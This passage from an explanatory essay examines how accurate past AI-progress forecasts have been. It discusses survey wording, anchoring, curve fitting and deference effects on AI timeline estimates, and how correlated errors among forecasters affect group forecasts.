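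The median forecast was a wait of about thirty years, but the actual wait was 21 months, roughly one-seventeenth as long. Forecasters needed a shorter median, because a wider range alone would hardly have fixed the error. On a lognormal curve with a median of thirty years, 21 months falls at the 10th percentile only if the 90th percentile is more than 500 years away. Anyone with the same median and a narrower lognormal curve gave less than a 10% chance to a wait of 21 months or less.

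LEAP panelists answered a similar question in August and September 2025. According to Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025), experts gave a median chance of 10% that AI would solve a Millennium Prize problem, or substantially help to solve one, by 2027, 20% by 2030, and 60% by 2040. Todd put the chance at 7% by the end of 2027. This result alone doesn't show that the panel was badly calibrated.

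The panelists' reasons help explain the low numbers. Many pointed out that mathematicians had solved only one of the seven problems in 25 years, or argued that existing kinds of AI couldn't invent the new concepts required. Others noted that the prize rules require at least two years of checking after publication, which made an official award by 2027 almost impossible. These panelists could have given a low probability while expecting AI to find a proof quickly. Panelists with high forecasts often cited a January 2025 statement by the head of Google DeepMind that the company was close to solving one of the problems.

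### Predictions by company leaders and commentators

Todd found that leaders of AI companies were the main group to overestimate progress, though only slightly. A reader who took their "six months" to mean six to eighteen months would have been roughly right. The scenario "AI 2027" was also slightly too fast overall, and Todd cites an estimate that events have moved at 70–90% of its pace. But it underestimated revenue, projecting that the largest AI company would be bringing in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was bringing in about $65 billion.

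AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives a less flattering count. Of five well-known predictions that had come due by September 2026, only the one about Olympiad gold came true. The other four were too early, including Elon Musk's prediction of AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and Geoffrey Hinton's that AI would soon make radiologists obsolete. However, the site picks "the loudest public predictions", and dramatic claims get more attention than cautious ones.

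Lists of hits and misses also can't test calibration when nobody stated a probability. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, closes with about ten predictions for the following year. Its authors graded 69 of them from 2018 to 2025 and counted 33 as right, 13 as partly right and 23 as wrong. A full hit rate of 48% would be excellent calibration if they had given each prediction about a 50% chance, but badly overconfident if they had given each one 90%.

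### Forecasts made before 2022

Researchers in AI Impacts' 2016 survey did fairly well on nearer milestones. For each of 32 narrow tasks, they gave the dates by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance that AI could do it. *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"* (Levermore, 2023) reports that the medians of those answers implied about nine tasks would become possible within five and a half years. Patrick Levermore judged that ten had, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15 because some cases were debatable. Progress was faster than expected in writing text and code, and slower in games and robotics.

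Levermore also calculated a Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25. The researchers scored 0.19. Multiplying or dividing every predicted wait by 1.5 would have worsened the score to 0.26 or 0.27, so the group's forecasts for these tasks were not much too early or too late overall.

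The score also gives a rough test of overconfidence. If a forecaster's probabilities are exactly right, the expected score on an event with probability p is p(1 − p). With Levermore's approximate probabilities for the 32 tasks, this averages about 0.15, and luck would typically move the actual score by about 0.04 if the tasks were independent. The researchers' score of 0.19 is therefore compatible with good calibration. Levermore also rounded probabilities down, which made the score slightly worse than the researchers deserved.

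Metaculus forecasters erred in different directions on different subjects. Open Philanthropy (2023) examined 69 questions from a set it commissioned in 2019. Forecasters underestimated scores on AI benchmarks but overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. Across all the questions, their forecasts showed no bias. A 2021 analysis cited by Open Philanthropy found weak evidence that Metaculus users expected AI to progress faster than it did.

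The Metaculus ranges may have been too narrow at the low end. When a forecast turned out too high, the outcome fell below the 10th percentile more often than between the 10th and 50th, although good calibration would put four times as many outcomes in the second range. Open Philanthropy's overall test found no miscalibration, but 69 questions are too few to detect it reliably. At the usual 5% threshold, as many as a quarter of outcomes could have fallen below the 10th percentile without the test detecting a problem.

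Open Philanthropy also reported that about 70% of the predictions beat a forecast that spreads probability evenly over the permitted range. In a reply to the forum version, Prieto's *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (2023), a Metaculus employee pointed out that even a perfect forecast for the total of two dice beats an even spread only two times in three, because the less common totals still come up. So 70% is not necessarily a poor result. The employee also asked whether forecasters would underestimate progress on benchmarks again, and the tournament and LEAP results suggest that they did.

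The usual source on older predictions of human-level AI is a 2012 study by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala of 95 published dates. They concluded that expert predictions contradicted one another and looked much like both non-expert predictions and past failures. AI Impacts' *Accuracy of AI Predictions* (2015) warns that errors in the analysis cast doubt on the similarity between experts and non-experts. The disagreement is safer evidence of error, because the dates in such collections differ by around a century and many of them must therefore be wrong by decades.

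The claim that people always place human-level AI 15 to 25 years ahead also comes from Armstrong and Sotala's work. AI Impacts found only weak evidence that predictions cluster about twenty years ahead, and little reason to call this a bias. The predicted wait has not stayed constant in later surveys. Sarma and colleagues note that the median date for high-level machine intelligence moved from 2061 in a survey conducted in 2016 and published in 2018 to 2047 in the 2023 survey. The expected wait therefore fell from 45 years to 24. Sarma and colleagues leave open whether researchers were responding to evidence or falling back on the habit of predicting AI in 15 to 25 years.

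### Why the errors point in different directions

Part of the pattern comes from which errors are visible at a given time. Nobody has built AGI, so every prediction of AGI whose date has passed was too early, while predictions that are too late can't be identified until AGI arrives. The reverse holds for a milestone that AI has reached. By 2026, the 2054 median forecast for a famous mathematics problem was clearly too late, but if AI had progressed slowly, nobody could have called the forecast too early until 2054.

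Questions with a fixed date avoid this problem, because anyone can check a benchmark score at the end of 2025, whether it is high or low. The shortfall in benchmark forecasts is therefore a real error rather than a result of which questions came due first.

AI Impacts suggested that selection also skews predictions, because people who enter the field tend to be optimistic about it and bold predictions are more likely to get published. It guessed that public statements run less than a decade earlier than survey answers, and that optimism among people in the field makes their predictions about two decades earlier. Those guesses predate the recent fast progress and concern human-level AI, so they can't be used to correct benchmark forecasts.

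Superforecasters probably erred the other way because they rely on how often similar things have happened before. This works for most questions, as the success of the "no change" rule in the 2022 tournament shows, but it fails when a trend is steep. One Millennium Prize problem was solved in 25 years, and that rate is a sensible starting point for predicting the next solution only if the solvers stay roughly as capable as before. Todd was not attached to past frequencies but still forecast too low, partly because he doubted that the faster progress since 2024 would last.

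A group's tendency to forecast too early or too late can also change. By spring 2026, superforecasters on the LEAP panel expected AI to complete eight-hour software tasks with 80% success by 2028, two years earlier than the experts did. Someone who still moved every superforecaster's date earlier because of the 2022 tournament could be correcting an error the group had already fixed.

### What the results mean for AGI dates

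Several missed forecasts can come from the same mistake. If the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament were independent, the superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen. But they weren't independent, because better language models helped to produce all of them. At the other extreme, if the least likely outcome could happen only when the other three did, the chance of all four would be the smallest probability, 2.3%. For the experts, the corresponding chances are 1 in 500 and 8.6%. The superforecasters look worse than the experts under either assumption, but the evidence against them is far weaker than four separate failures would be.

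The scored forecasts also cover short periods, usually one to three years, whereas many AGI forecasts run for decades. In the spring 2026 LEAP survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and a median year of 2050 if that happens. A reader might correct that date using FrontierMath, where a score that experts expected in about five years arrived in little more than one. Subtracting the four-year error gives 2046. If errors instead grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, dividing the 24-year wait by four gives 2032. The FrontierMath result fits both corrections equally well, so it supports giving more weight to early dates but doesn't show how much.

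Accuracy on short-term questions doesn't reliably show whose long-term forecasts to trust. The Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between tournament participants' short-run accuracy and their views on long-term risks to humanity. This finding concerns risks rather than AGI dates, but it is a reason not to treat a good year of benchmark forecasts as a qualification for predicting the 2040s.

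Benchmarks also measure something narrower than the milestones people care about. The AI Digest respondents were about right on benchmarks, and their median date for high-level machine intelligence was 2030. AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* observes that this would "naively" suggest that AI is on track for 2030. But respondents with later dates forecast the year's results just as well. Epoch AI explains that people can expect the same scores and disagree about what they mean. What the scores mean is one of the main disagreements between Eli Lifland, who expected AGI around 2031, and Ege Erdil, who has argued for a wait of several decades.

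AI's effects on the wider economy give the later camp some support. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by late 2026, and there hasn't been one. Revenue supports the earlier camp, since forecasters underestimated it in both 2025 and 2026. LEAP's superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to reach $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, and it passed $100 billion in July.

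In the tournament, the median of everyone's forecasts was more accurate than a typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation, so a person can't assume the group's accuracy applies to their own AGI date. A group median can also look moderate when its members disagree widely. A tenth of LEAP's experts put the chance of AI helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2040 at 95% or more, while another tenth put it at 10% or less.

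Murphy and colleagues estimate that 49% of the variation in LEAP forecasts comes from individual forecasters' stated uncertainty and 51% from disagreement between forecasters. If "variation" means variance, a typical panelist's standard deviation is 70% of the whole panel's (√0.49 = 0.7). Panelists who thought their colleagues' judgment was as good as their own would therefore need ranges about 1.4 times as wide as those they gave.

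## How question wording and supplied numbers move the answer

People often give a different forecast when the question is reworded or they are shown a number first. In surveys of AI researchers, small changes in wording have moved the median date for human-level AI by decades. Laboratory experiments show that even an obviously random number can shift an estimate.

### The wheel experiment

Tversky and Kahneman described the classic anchoring experiment in 1974. They rigged a wheel marked from 0 to 100 to stop at 10 or 65, then spun it in front of participants. Each participant said whether the percentage of United Nations members that were African countries was higher or lower than the number on the wheel, then estimated the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

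The anchoring index, which Karen Jacowitz and Kahneman introduced in 1995, measures how far estimates follow the anchors. It is the difference between the two groups' median estimates divided by the difference between their anchors. For the wheel, the index is (45 − 25) / (65 − 10), or about 0.36. An index of 0 means the anchors had no effect, and an index of 1 means the medians were as far apart as the anchors. Jacowitz and Kahneman found an average of about 0.49 across fifteen general-knowledge questions.

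Suppose a researcher asks half of a group whether AGI will arrive before or after 2030, and the other half whether it will arrive before or after 2060, then asks everyone to estimate the date. In the wheel-of-fortune anchoring experiment, the difference between the groups' median answers was about 36% of the difference between the numbers they were shown. If the same ratio held here, the two groups' median dates would be about 11 years apart.

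The basic anchoring effect replicates well. In 2014 a large replication project repeated four of Jacowitz and Kahneman's questions with more than 6,000 people, and all four showed anchoring, more strongly than in the original study. Numbers that people merely notice have a much weaker effect. A follow-up project in 2018 tested whether people expected a phone called the P97 to sell better than one called the P17, and found almost no difference. A forecaster who glimpses "2027" in a headline is therefore probably less influenced by it than one who has just answered a question about whether AGI will arrive by 2027.

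Anchors also affect experts. In a 1987 study by Gregory Northcraft and Margaret Neale, estate agents toured a house and read an information packet in which only the asking price varied. The highest and lowest asking prices were about $18,000 apart, and the agents' average valuations differed by about $7,400, an anchoring index of 0.41. Business students had an index of 0.48. Few agents mentioned the asking price as one of the main reasons for their valuation.

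Birte Englich, Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack ran similar experiments with German legal professionals in 2006. In one, participants rolled dice that the researchers had loaded to total 3 or 9, then sentenced a fictional shoplifter. Participants had no reason to think the roll was relevant to the case, yet the average sentence was about five months after a 3 and about eight months after a 9. Only a few dozen people took part, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

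### Why anchors work

Tversky and Kahneman explained both anchoring and narrow ranges by proposing that people adjust from a starting number but stop too soon. This explanation works best when people supply the starting point themselves. Someone who doesn't know when George Washington became president may start from 1776, which they know is too early, and move forward only until the date seems plausible. A forecaster who starts from last year's estimate may do the same.

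Mussweiler and Strack proposed instead that anchoring works through selective recall. To decide whether AGI will arrive before 2030, a person first imagines that it will, which brings to mind fast-rising test scores and large investments. The person is still thinking of those facts when estimating a date. A question about 2060 would have brought to mind unreliable robots and earlier disappointments.

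Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon argued that an anchor can change how people use a scale without changing what they believe. In their experiments, people who had just estimated the weight of a wolf gave lower estimates for a giraffe, because a thousand pounds seems like a lot after thinking about a wolf. Similarly, someone who has been discussing 2027 may say "2035" to mean "a long way off", but say "2050" on another day even though their belief hasn't changed.

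Each explanation suggests a different precaution. Adjusting further from the anchor helps if people stop too soon, and looking for evidence against the anchor helps if they recall evidence selectively. Answering on a second scale, such as a probability instead of a year, can expose a distorted scale. Experiments support all three explanations in some settings, so a forecaster has reason to take more than one precaution.

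### Anchoring, framing and learning

People can reasonably change an answer when given a number that carries information. The asking price of a house reflects what its owner thinks it is worth, so it was reasonable for the estate agents to adjust their valuations somewhat towards it. The wheel and the dice are clearer evidence of anchoring because their numbers carried no information.

A framing effect is a change in people's answers when the same event is described differently, with or without a number. If the new wording describes a different event, their answers should change, and that change is not a bias.

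One way to tell anchoring from learning is to ask how the number got into the question. A forecaster told that the best AI system scores 55% on a test should use that figure. If a survey writer chose "2040" only because it was a round number, the forecaster should give the same date they would have given if the question had said "2050".

### Tasks or occupations

The largest wording effect in AI surveys comes from asking about two milestones that sound almost identical. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) reports a 2023 survey of researchers who had published in leading AI venues. Each respondent was randomly assigned a question about either high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which covers every task, or full automation of labor (FAOL), which covers every occupation. Both questions included an instruction to consider whether automation was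 feasible, not whether anyone would adopt it.

An occupation is largely a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task should be able to do every occupation. FAOL should therefore come no later than HLMI, or at most shortly afterwards. Researchers have put it much later in all three surveys with published results for both questions:

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
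|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2138 | 77 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

A 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues can't fill the gap in this series. According to AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the 2019 survey changed the definition of HLMI and many other questions, so much of its data is not directly comparable.

Grace and colleagues do not know what causes the gap. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption, so the FAOL group may have allowed for wars or other disasters. Before answering, the FAOL group also estimated when AI could replace truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated. Some people may also have thought of physical work only when asked about occupations,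 or ignored the instruction about adoption.

Naming an occupation that will be hard to automate could work like selective recall, because it brings to mind reasons for a long wait. The question supplies no number, so this would not be anchoring on one. Asking the same warm-up questions before the HLMI question would show how much of the gap they cause.

Sarma and colleagues treat the 69-year gap as a framing effect, but they describe HLMI as AI that can do most human professions as well as a typical human, a definition from an older survey. Under that easier definition, researchers could reasonably expect full automation to come much later than HLMI, and the gap would be far less surprising. At least part of the gap is hard to justify under the definition that respondents actually saw.

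News articles that give a date from the survey usually give only the earlier one. In an analysis for AI Impacts, Tom Adamczewski checked twenty articles that cited the 2023 results. Six gave only the HLMI date, one gave both the HLMI and FAOL dates, and thirteen gave neither. Readers of those six may never learn that an almost equivalent question produced 2116 instead of 2047.

### Supplying the year or the probability

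The researchers also varied the format of the questions. They asked half of the respondents how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being feasible. They gave the other half a set of years and asked for the probability by each. AI Impacts reports these median answers for HLMI in 2023:

| Probability supplied | Median wait given | Years supplied | Median probability given |
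|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| 50% | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| 90% | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

People asked for a date gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while people given years and asked for probabilities put the even chance at 40 years. When Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers and combined them, the estimates were 17 and 34 years, respectively. Forecasts in the 2016 and 2022 surveys were also later when the question supplied the years.

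The difference was large for narrower questions too. When the researchers supplied the year 2043, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could replace retail salespeople by then. Among respondents who were instead asked for the year when the chance would reach 50%, about 85% named 2043 or earlier.

One possible reason is that asking for the 90% date implies that such a date exists. Respondents could write "never", and a few did, but most people probably look for a year. People who are given specific years can express the same doubt by entering a low probability for each. The supplied years may also act as anchors, since a question about the next 40 years makes a 40-year wait seem reasonable. To test this, researchers would have to give different people different sets of years in the same format.

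Changes from one survey to the next are easier to interpret than the dates themselves. The combined HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, which is less than the 17-year difference between the two formats. But even in the format that gives later dates, the expected wait in 2023 was 34 years, shorter than the combined wait of 37 years in 2022. Researchers therefore expected HLMI sooner than they had in 2022, though we can't tell from the survey which format gives the better date.

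### Turning three answers into a curve

Each of these researchers gave only three pairs of years and probabilities, and the survey team fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with two adjustable parameters, to each set. The team then averaged the probabilities from these curves for each year. The headline date is the year when that average reached 50%.

A curve with two parameters can pass through two points exactly, but usually not through three. Adamczewski found that most of the fits were acceptable, but that the method sometimes matched two answers and missed the third by a wide margin. One respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance of arriving within 150 years, but the fitted curve, which the respondent never saw, put the chance at 99.98%.

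For some respondents, the 50% date comes entirely from extending the curve beyond the answers they gave. Respondents who received fixed years for FAOL estimated its chance within 10, 20 and 50 years. The median answer for 50 years was only 10%, so at least half of this group never gave a probability near 50%.

The type of curve fitted to one person's answers can greatly change the resulting timeline. Suppose someone gives FAOL a 2% chance within 20 years and a 10% chance within 50. A gamma curve through those two points reaches 50% after about 160 years, while a lognormal curve reaches it after about 230. Averaging across people reduces this problem, and Adamczewski found that changing the type of curve hardly affected the group results.

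The method of combining people's answers matters more. Adamczewski preferred to take the median probability for each year instead of the mean, though with very low confidence that this was an improvement, and to pool the HLMI and FAOL answers. The combined forecast gave a 20% chance by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103. The original method had put the 80% date at 2110 for HLMI and 2843 for FAOL. When people compare their own timelines with "what experts think", the expert forecast therefore depends partly on choices analysts made after the survey.

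### Percentages or odds

The organisers of the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament found an even larger effect when they surveyed the public. The median answers from 912 college graduates were a 5% chance that humanity would be extinct by 2100 and a 2% chance that AI would cause its extinction. When a follow-up survey of the same pool asked for answers in the form "1 in X", the medians fell to 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI.

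The first estimate was 750,000 times as high as its replacement, and the estimate for AI was 600,000 times as high as its replacement. The much-discussed disagreement between the tournament's experts and superforecasters was only sixfold. Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* gives their median estimates for extinction from any cause as 6% and 1%, respectively.

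The follow-up survey switched to asking for odds and also added ten examples of probabilities, including a 1 in 300,000 lifetime chance of dying from lightning and a 1 in 10 million chance that a newborn will become US president. The examples may have anchored people on tiny numbers or taught them how small some probabilities are. The switch to odds may also have mattered by itself. A commenter on the announcement suggested separating these causes by giving one group the rare events as percentages and another group more common events as odds.

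The result doesn't show that 1 in 30 million is the better estimate. In AI Impacts' FAQ, Katja Grace, who leads the survey of AI researchers, doubts that its respondents' 5% for extinction really stands for a tiny probability. She points out that someone who believes 0.0001% and wants to enter a whole number would choose 0% or 1%. Many researchers also gave 10% or more, and those who had thought most about the effects of advanced AI gave similar or slightly higher answers than the rest. As far as she knows, the effect has appeared only once.

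This problem probably affects AI timeline estimates more at the ends of the distribution than near the median, where people can picture the probabilities easily. A forecaster who gives a 2% chance that AGI will arrive within six months should check whether they would also accept "1 in 50", or whether 2% was only the smallest percentage that came to mind.

### A disputed question about the speed of progress

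In the first report from the LEAP expert panel, the wording of one question changed what the answers meant. Panelists read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by the end of 2030, then predicted what percentage of the panel would choose each one, at that time, as the best match for what had happened. The report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance of rapid progress, but the question had asked for shares of the panel, not the probability of each scenario.

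In *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey*, Yarrow Bouchard (2025) uses an election forecast to illustrate that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A candidate predicted to get 55% of the vote may have a much higher than 55% chance of winning.

The forum writer titotal, in *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, separated three questions that the survey's report had conflated: the chance that progress will be rapid, the chance that "rapid" will be the panel's most common choice, and the share of panelists who will choose it. A panelist with consistent beliefs can give a different number for each.

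Suppose a panelist thinks there is a 23% chance of rapid progress, which is the number readers want to know. The panelist expects 90% of the panel to choose "rapid" if it happens and 20% to choose it otherwise. If the organisers score forecasts by squared error, as titotal reports they did, the panelist's best answer is the average share they expect, which is 0.23 × 90% + 0.77 × 20%, or about 36%. Under absolute error, the best answer would be 20%, because the panelist thinks that outcome is more likely than not.

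It is unclear which question the panelists answered. At least one superforecaster admitted to having misread it, and with the scenario descriptions it was three and a half pages long. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected the report to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. Its researchers defended the format, saying that they can score a prediction about the panel's votes in 2030, whereas people may never agree on whether progress was "rapid". They also pointed out that the report's main findings did not depend on this question, which was one of eighteen.

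Bouchard also worried that the slowest scenario could have anchored panelists by leading them to regard it as the least that would happen. That scenario already included AI that could do about half of freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and household robots that could make coffee and load a dishwasher. When the survey came out, the median forecast on Metaculus for a reliable household robot was mid-2032.

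One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" also covers slower progress than the slow scenario describes, and that some people thought the slow scenario had already happened. Both sides were partly guessing, because every panelist saw the same set of scenarios. Showing a random half of the panel an added scenario with almost no progress would test whether the lowest option affects the answers. The report needed correcting either way, because its original text misstated the question panelists were asked.

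### Outdated starting figures

Sometimes a supplied number misleads people because it is wrong or out of date. The AI Digest survey for 2025 gave respondents a figure of $4.7 billion for the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. The OpenAI part of that figure dated from August 2024. Epoch AI puts the combined total for the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion.

The median forecast of $16 billion for the end of 2025 implied growth of 3.4 times from the outdated figure in the survey. The same growth from the more recent figure of $6.4 billion would have given about $21.8 billion, so the outdated figure accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14.4 billion error. Epoch AI reaches a similar conclusion, since even tripling $6.4 billion gives only $19.2 billion, well below the actual $30.4 billion.

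Epoch AI also considered whether people had predicted revenue for the whole year instead of the annualised rate at year-end. Of 33 written explanations, nine clearly used the annualised rate, two clearly used full-year revenue, and 22 were vague. This confusion is unlikely to explain much, because anyone who multiplied the supplied figure by a growth rate would have got an annualised forecast anyway.

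The median forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, was about seven points too high, even though some respondents reasoned from an outdated, low score. The survey first gave the best score as 55%, and its organisers updated the reference figures several weeks later, after OpenAI's o3 model had reached 71.7%. Using the old score should have lowered those respondents' forecasts, but it apparently mattered less than respondents' arguments that AI companies were working hard on this test and that scores usually climb quickly once they start to rise.

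By the definition of anchoring used here, the revenue error came mostly from trusting an outdated figure rather than from anchoring. People had good reason to trust the figure and would have forecast more accurately if it had been current. It would have been anchoring if they had known the figure was old and still stayed too close to it. The remedy is to check a figure's date and source before extrapolating from it.

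People can also overlook a supplied number they need. The survey's background information implied that the average score on RE-Bench, the set of AI research problems, could not exceed about 1.82. Some respondents predicted higher scores, and Epoch AI suspects they never considered the limit.

### Asking yourself in several forms

A forecaster can check for these effects by answering the same question in several forms. They first define the milestone and write down the dates by which they think it has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving. On another day, without looking at those answers, they write down the probability that it will arrive within 10, 20 and 40 years. They can also estimate the chance that it will *not* have arrived by each date, and restate any very small probability as odds.

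In a 2008 experiment by Edward Vul and Harold Pashler, the average of a person's two guesses at a factual question was more accurate than either guess alone, and waiting three weeks between guesses increased the benefit. The gain may be smaller for AI timelines, which are harder to estimate than the answers to factual questions, but on a second attempt a person can still think of reasons they missed the first time.

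Suppose that in 2026 a forecaster chooses 2029, 2036 and 2056 as the years by which a milestone has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of happening. A week later they choose probabilities for given years instead, and answer 30% by 2036, 50% by 2046 and 75% by 2066. Their probability for 2036 has fallen from 50% to 30%. Before averaging the two, they should look for the reason they differ. Perhaps they assumed steady investment when choosing dates but remembered the possibility of a long slump when choosing probabilities. If the forecast is supposed to include slumps, they should keep the second set of answers.

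Forecasters should also compare closely related milestones. If machines that can do every task can also do every occupation, the chance of full automation of labor by any date must be at least as high as the chance of HLMI by that date. A forecaster who gives HLMI a 50% chance by 2047 and full automation only 20% by the same year is either being inconsistent or assuming that full automation requires something HLMI does not, such as physical work or legal permission. Writing down any such requirement will show which.

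If the forecaster can't find a reason for the gap between their two sets of answers, they can average the probabilities. The chance by 2036 becomes 40%. For 2046, the first set gives about 70%, halfway between its answers for 2036 and 2056, and the second set gives 50%, so the average is about 60%. The combined median is then about 2041. Even if the first set implied certainty by 2066, the average for that year would be only 87.5%. An 80% interval ends where the probability reaches 90%, so the combined interval has to end after 2066, at least ten years later than the forecaster's first answer.

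## Forming an estimate before reading other people's

A forecaster can ignore a round number that a survey writer happened to pick, but another forecaster's date usually carries some information. It may reflect months of work, or it may be copied from a date the reader has already seen, in which case it adds nothing. Many people therefore recommend writing down an estimate before looking at anyone else's. Experiments support this advice more clearly for a group that wants a good collective forecast than for a person who only wants their own estimate to be accurate.

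### Whose timelines people repeat

In 2022 Sam Clarke, an AI governance researcher, suspected that most people who state an AI timeline have not worked it out for themselves. In *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to*, Clarke worried that people treat each other's dates as independent when "all our knowledge about timelines stems from the same (e.g.) ten people".

Clarke expected this to make people overconfident, because they would overestimate how much evidence they had and be too slow to change their minds. People who talk to each other a lot might also settle on similar dates for no good reason. And if people don't mention that they are deferring, they don't have to check whether they are doing it sensibly. Clarke did see one possible benefit, since it can be useful for different groups to do serious work based on different assumptions about timing.

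Clarke then invited readers of the EA Forum and LessWrong to name the three people they deferred to most on timelines, and 91 replied in October 2022. According to Clarke's *Deference on AI timelines* (2023), the two most common answers were the respondent's own independent impression and Ajeya Cotra, each given at least twice as often as any other. Cotra's "biological anchors" report used the human brain as a guide to how much computation human-level AI might need, and estimated when AI developers could afford that much. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky, all well-known writers on AI risk, came next, each with roughly twice as many mentions as anyone below the four.

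Even this short list overstates the variety of opinion. Clarke grouped Cotra, Karnofsky and Christiano together because their views depended on similar assumptions or arguments. A commenter suspected that some of the less popular figures were following the popular ones.

Respondents chose to take part, and people with their own view of timelines may have been more likely to reply. Some may also have claimed an independent impression because they didn't like to admit, even to themselves, that they lacked one. A commenter suggested that a better title would be "Who do people *claim* to defer to?" Respondents also had to decide how much checking makes a borrowed view independent. The survey can't confirm that there are about ten sources, but it does show that this group deferred mostly to a few people.

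Timeline estimates may still rely on a small group of people, as they did in 2022, though the group has changed. In a 2026 comment on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, a reader called the AI Futures Project's model a great start but "limited to a handful of thinkers". Cotra has since said that she defers heavily on timelines to Ryan Greenblatt and to engineers at METR and Redwood Research, who have more hands-on experience with the most capable AI systems. Someone who treats Cotra's and Greenblatt's estimates as independent is therefore partly counting Greenblatt's twice.

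### What fifty similar forecasts are worth

Statisticians can put a number on this double counting. Suppose n forecasters each have errors with variance σ², and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of r. The variance of their average forecast is σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. If m forecasters had unrelated errors, the variance of their average would be σ²/m. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent forecasts:

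m = n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

For fifty forecasts the result falls quickly as the correlation rises:

| Correlation between errors | Independent forecasts that fifty are worth |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50 |
| 0.1 | 8.5 |
| 0.3 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 |

Collecting more forecasts hardly helps, because if the correlation between them is r, they can never be equivalent to more than 1/r independent forecasts. When r is 0.8, even a thousand forecasts are equivalent to fewer than 1.25 independent ones.

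A reader who overlooks the correlation between forecasters' errors will give far too narrow a range. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of eight years. Someone who treats fifty forecasts as independent will calculate a standard error of 1.1 years for their average and give an 80% interval about three years wide. If the correlation is 0.8, the standard error is 7.2 years and the interval should be about 18 years wide. The three-year interval would contain the truth only about 16% of the time.

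The formula also applies to Clarke's ten sources, whose number matters less than whether they are likely to be wrong in the same way. If fifty people copy ten independent forecasters, five people to each, the fifty forecasts are as informative as ten independent ones. But well-known forecasters read each other's work, and if the ten sources' errors have a correlation of 0.5, the fifty forecasts are only as informative as 1.8 independent ones.

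Nobody can measure how correlated forecasters' errors about AI timelines are until the milestone arrives. Agreement doesn't reveal the correlation, since forecasters may agree because each has good evidence or because they all relied on the same graph. *Do judges prefer advisors with dependent or independent errors?* (Wanzel, Rollwage and colleagues, 2021), a study of how people choose advisers, points out that advisers with shared errors usually agree more with each other and are less accurate. A reader who takes agreement as a sign of quality would therefore tend to pick the worse advice. It is more useful to ask where each forecast came from, and to count those that use the same model or extend the same trend as roughly one forecast.

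### How other people's numbers affect an estimate

In a typical advice experiment, participants estimate a quantity, see someone else's estimate and then give a final answer. They usually move too little toward the other person's estimate. Schultze (2010), in *Die Übernutzung nicht valider Ratschläge*, a dissertation on bad advice, calls this the most stable finding in the field.

People can also move too far toward other people's estimates. In *On the inability to ignore useless advice*, Schultze, Mojzisch and Schulz-Hardt told participants that some of the advice they received was useless. Participants in four experiments still adjusted their estimates toward it, and deliberate use of the advice didn't fully explain the adjustment. The researchers attribute this to anchoring. A forecaster may therefore be influenced by a date in a post even if they consider the post silly.

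Even informative advice can reduce the variety of opinion in a group. In *How social influence can undermine the wisdom of crowd effect* (2011), Lorenz, Rauhut and colleagues asked 144 students in Zurich six factual questions, such as how many murders there were in Switzerland in 2006. The students worked in groups of twelve, answered every question five times and earned money for accuracy. Between rounds, they saw the group's average answer on some questions, everyone's answers on others, and neither on the rest.

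When students saw other people's answers, their own answers converged, but the groups' combined answers did not become significantly more accurate. The truth became more likely to lie near the edge of the group's range or outside it, yet the students became more confident. An outsider consulting such a group would have seen twelve fairly confident people in close agreement, but would have had less reason to trust them than before they compared answers.

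The groups' combined error did fall slightly, especially when students saw the average. This may have been luck in how their guesses were distributed. Most guesses were too low, but a few very high ones pulled the average up, so seeing it could draw low guesses upward, toward the truth. The first guesses about murders averaged 838, when the true number was 198.

An identity that Lorenz and colleagues call the diversity prediction theorem explains how individuals can improve without improving the group. The squared error of a group's average equals the average squared error of its members minus the variance of their forecasts. Suppose one forecaster says 2029, another says 2039, and the milestone arrives in 2035. Their squared errors are 36 and 16, which average 26, and the variance of their forecasts is 25. The average forecast, 2034, is one year off, so its squared error is 1, which equals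 26 minus 25.

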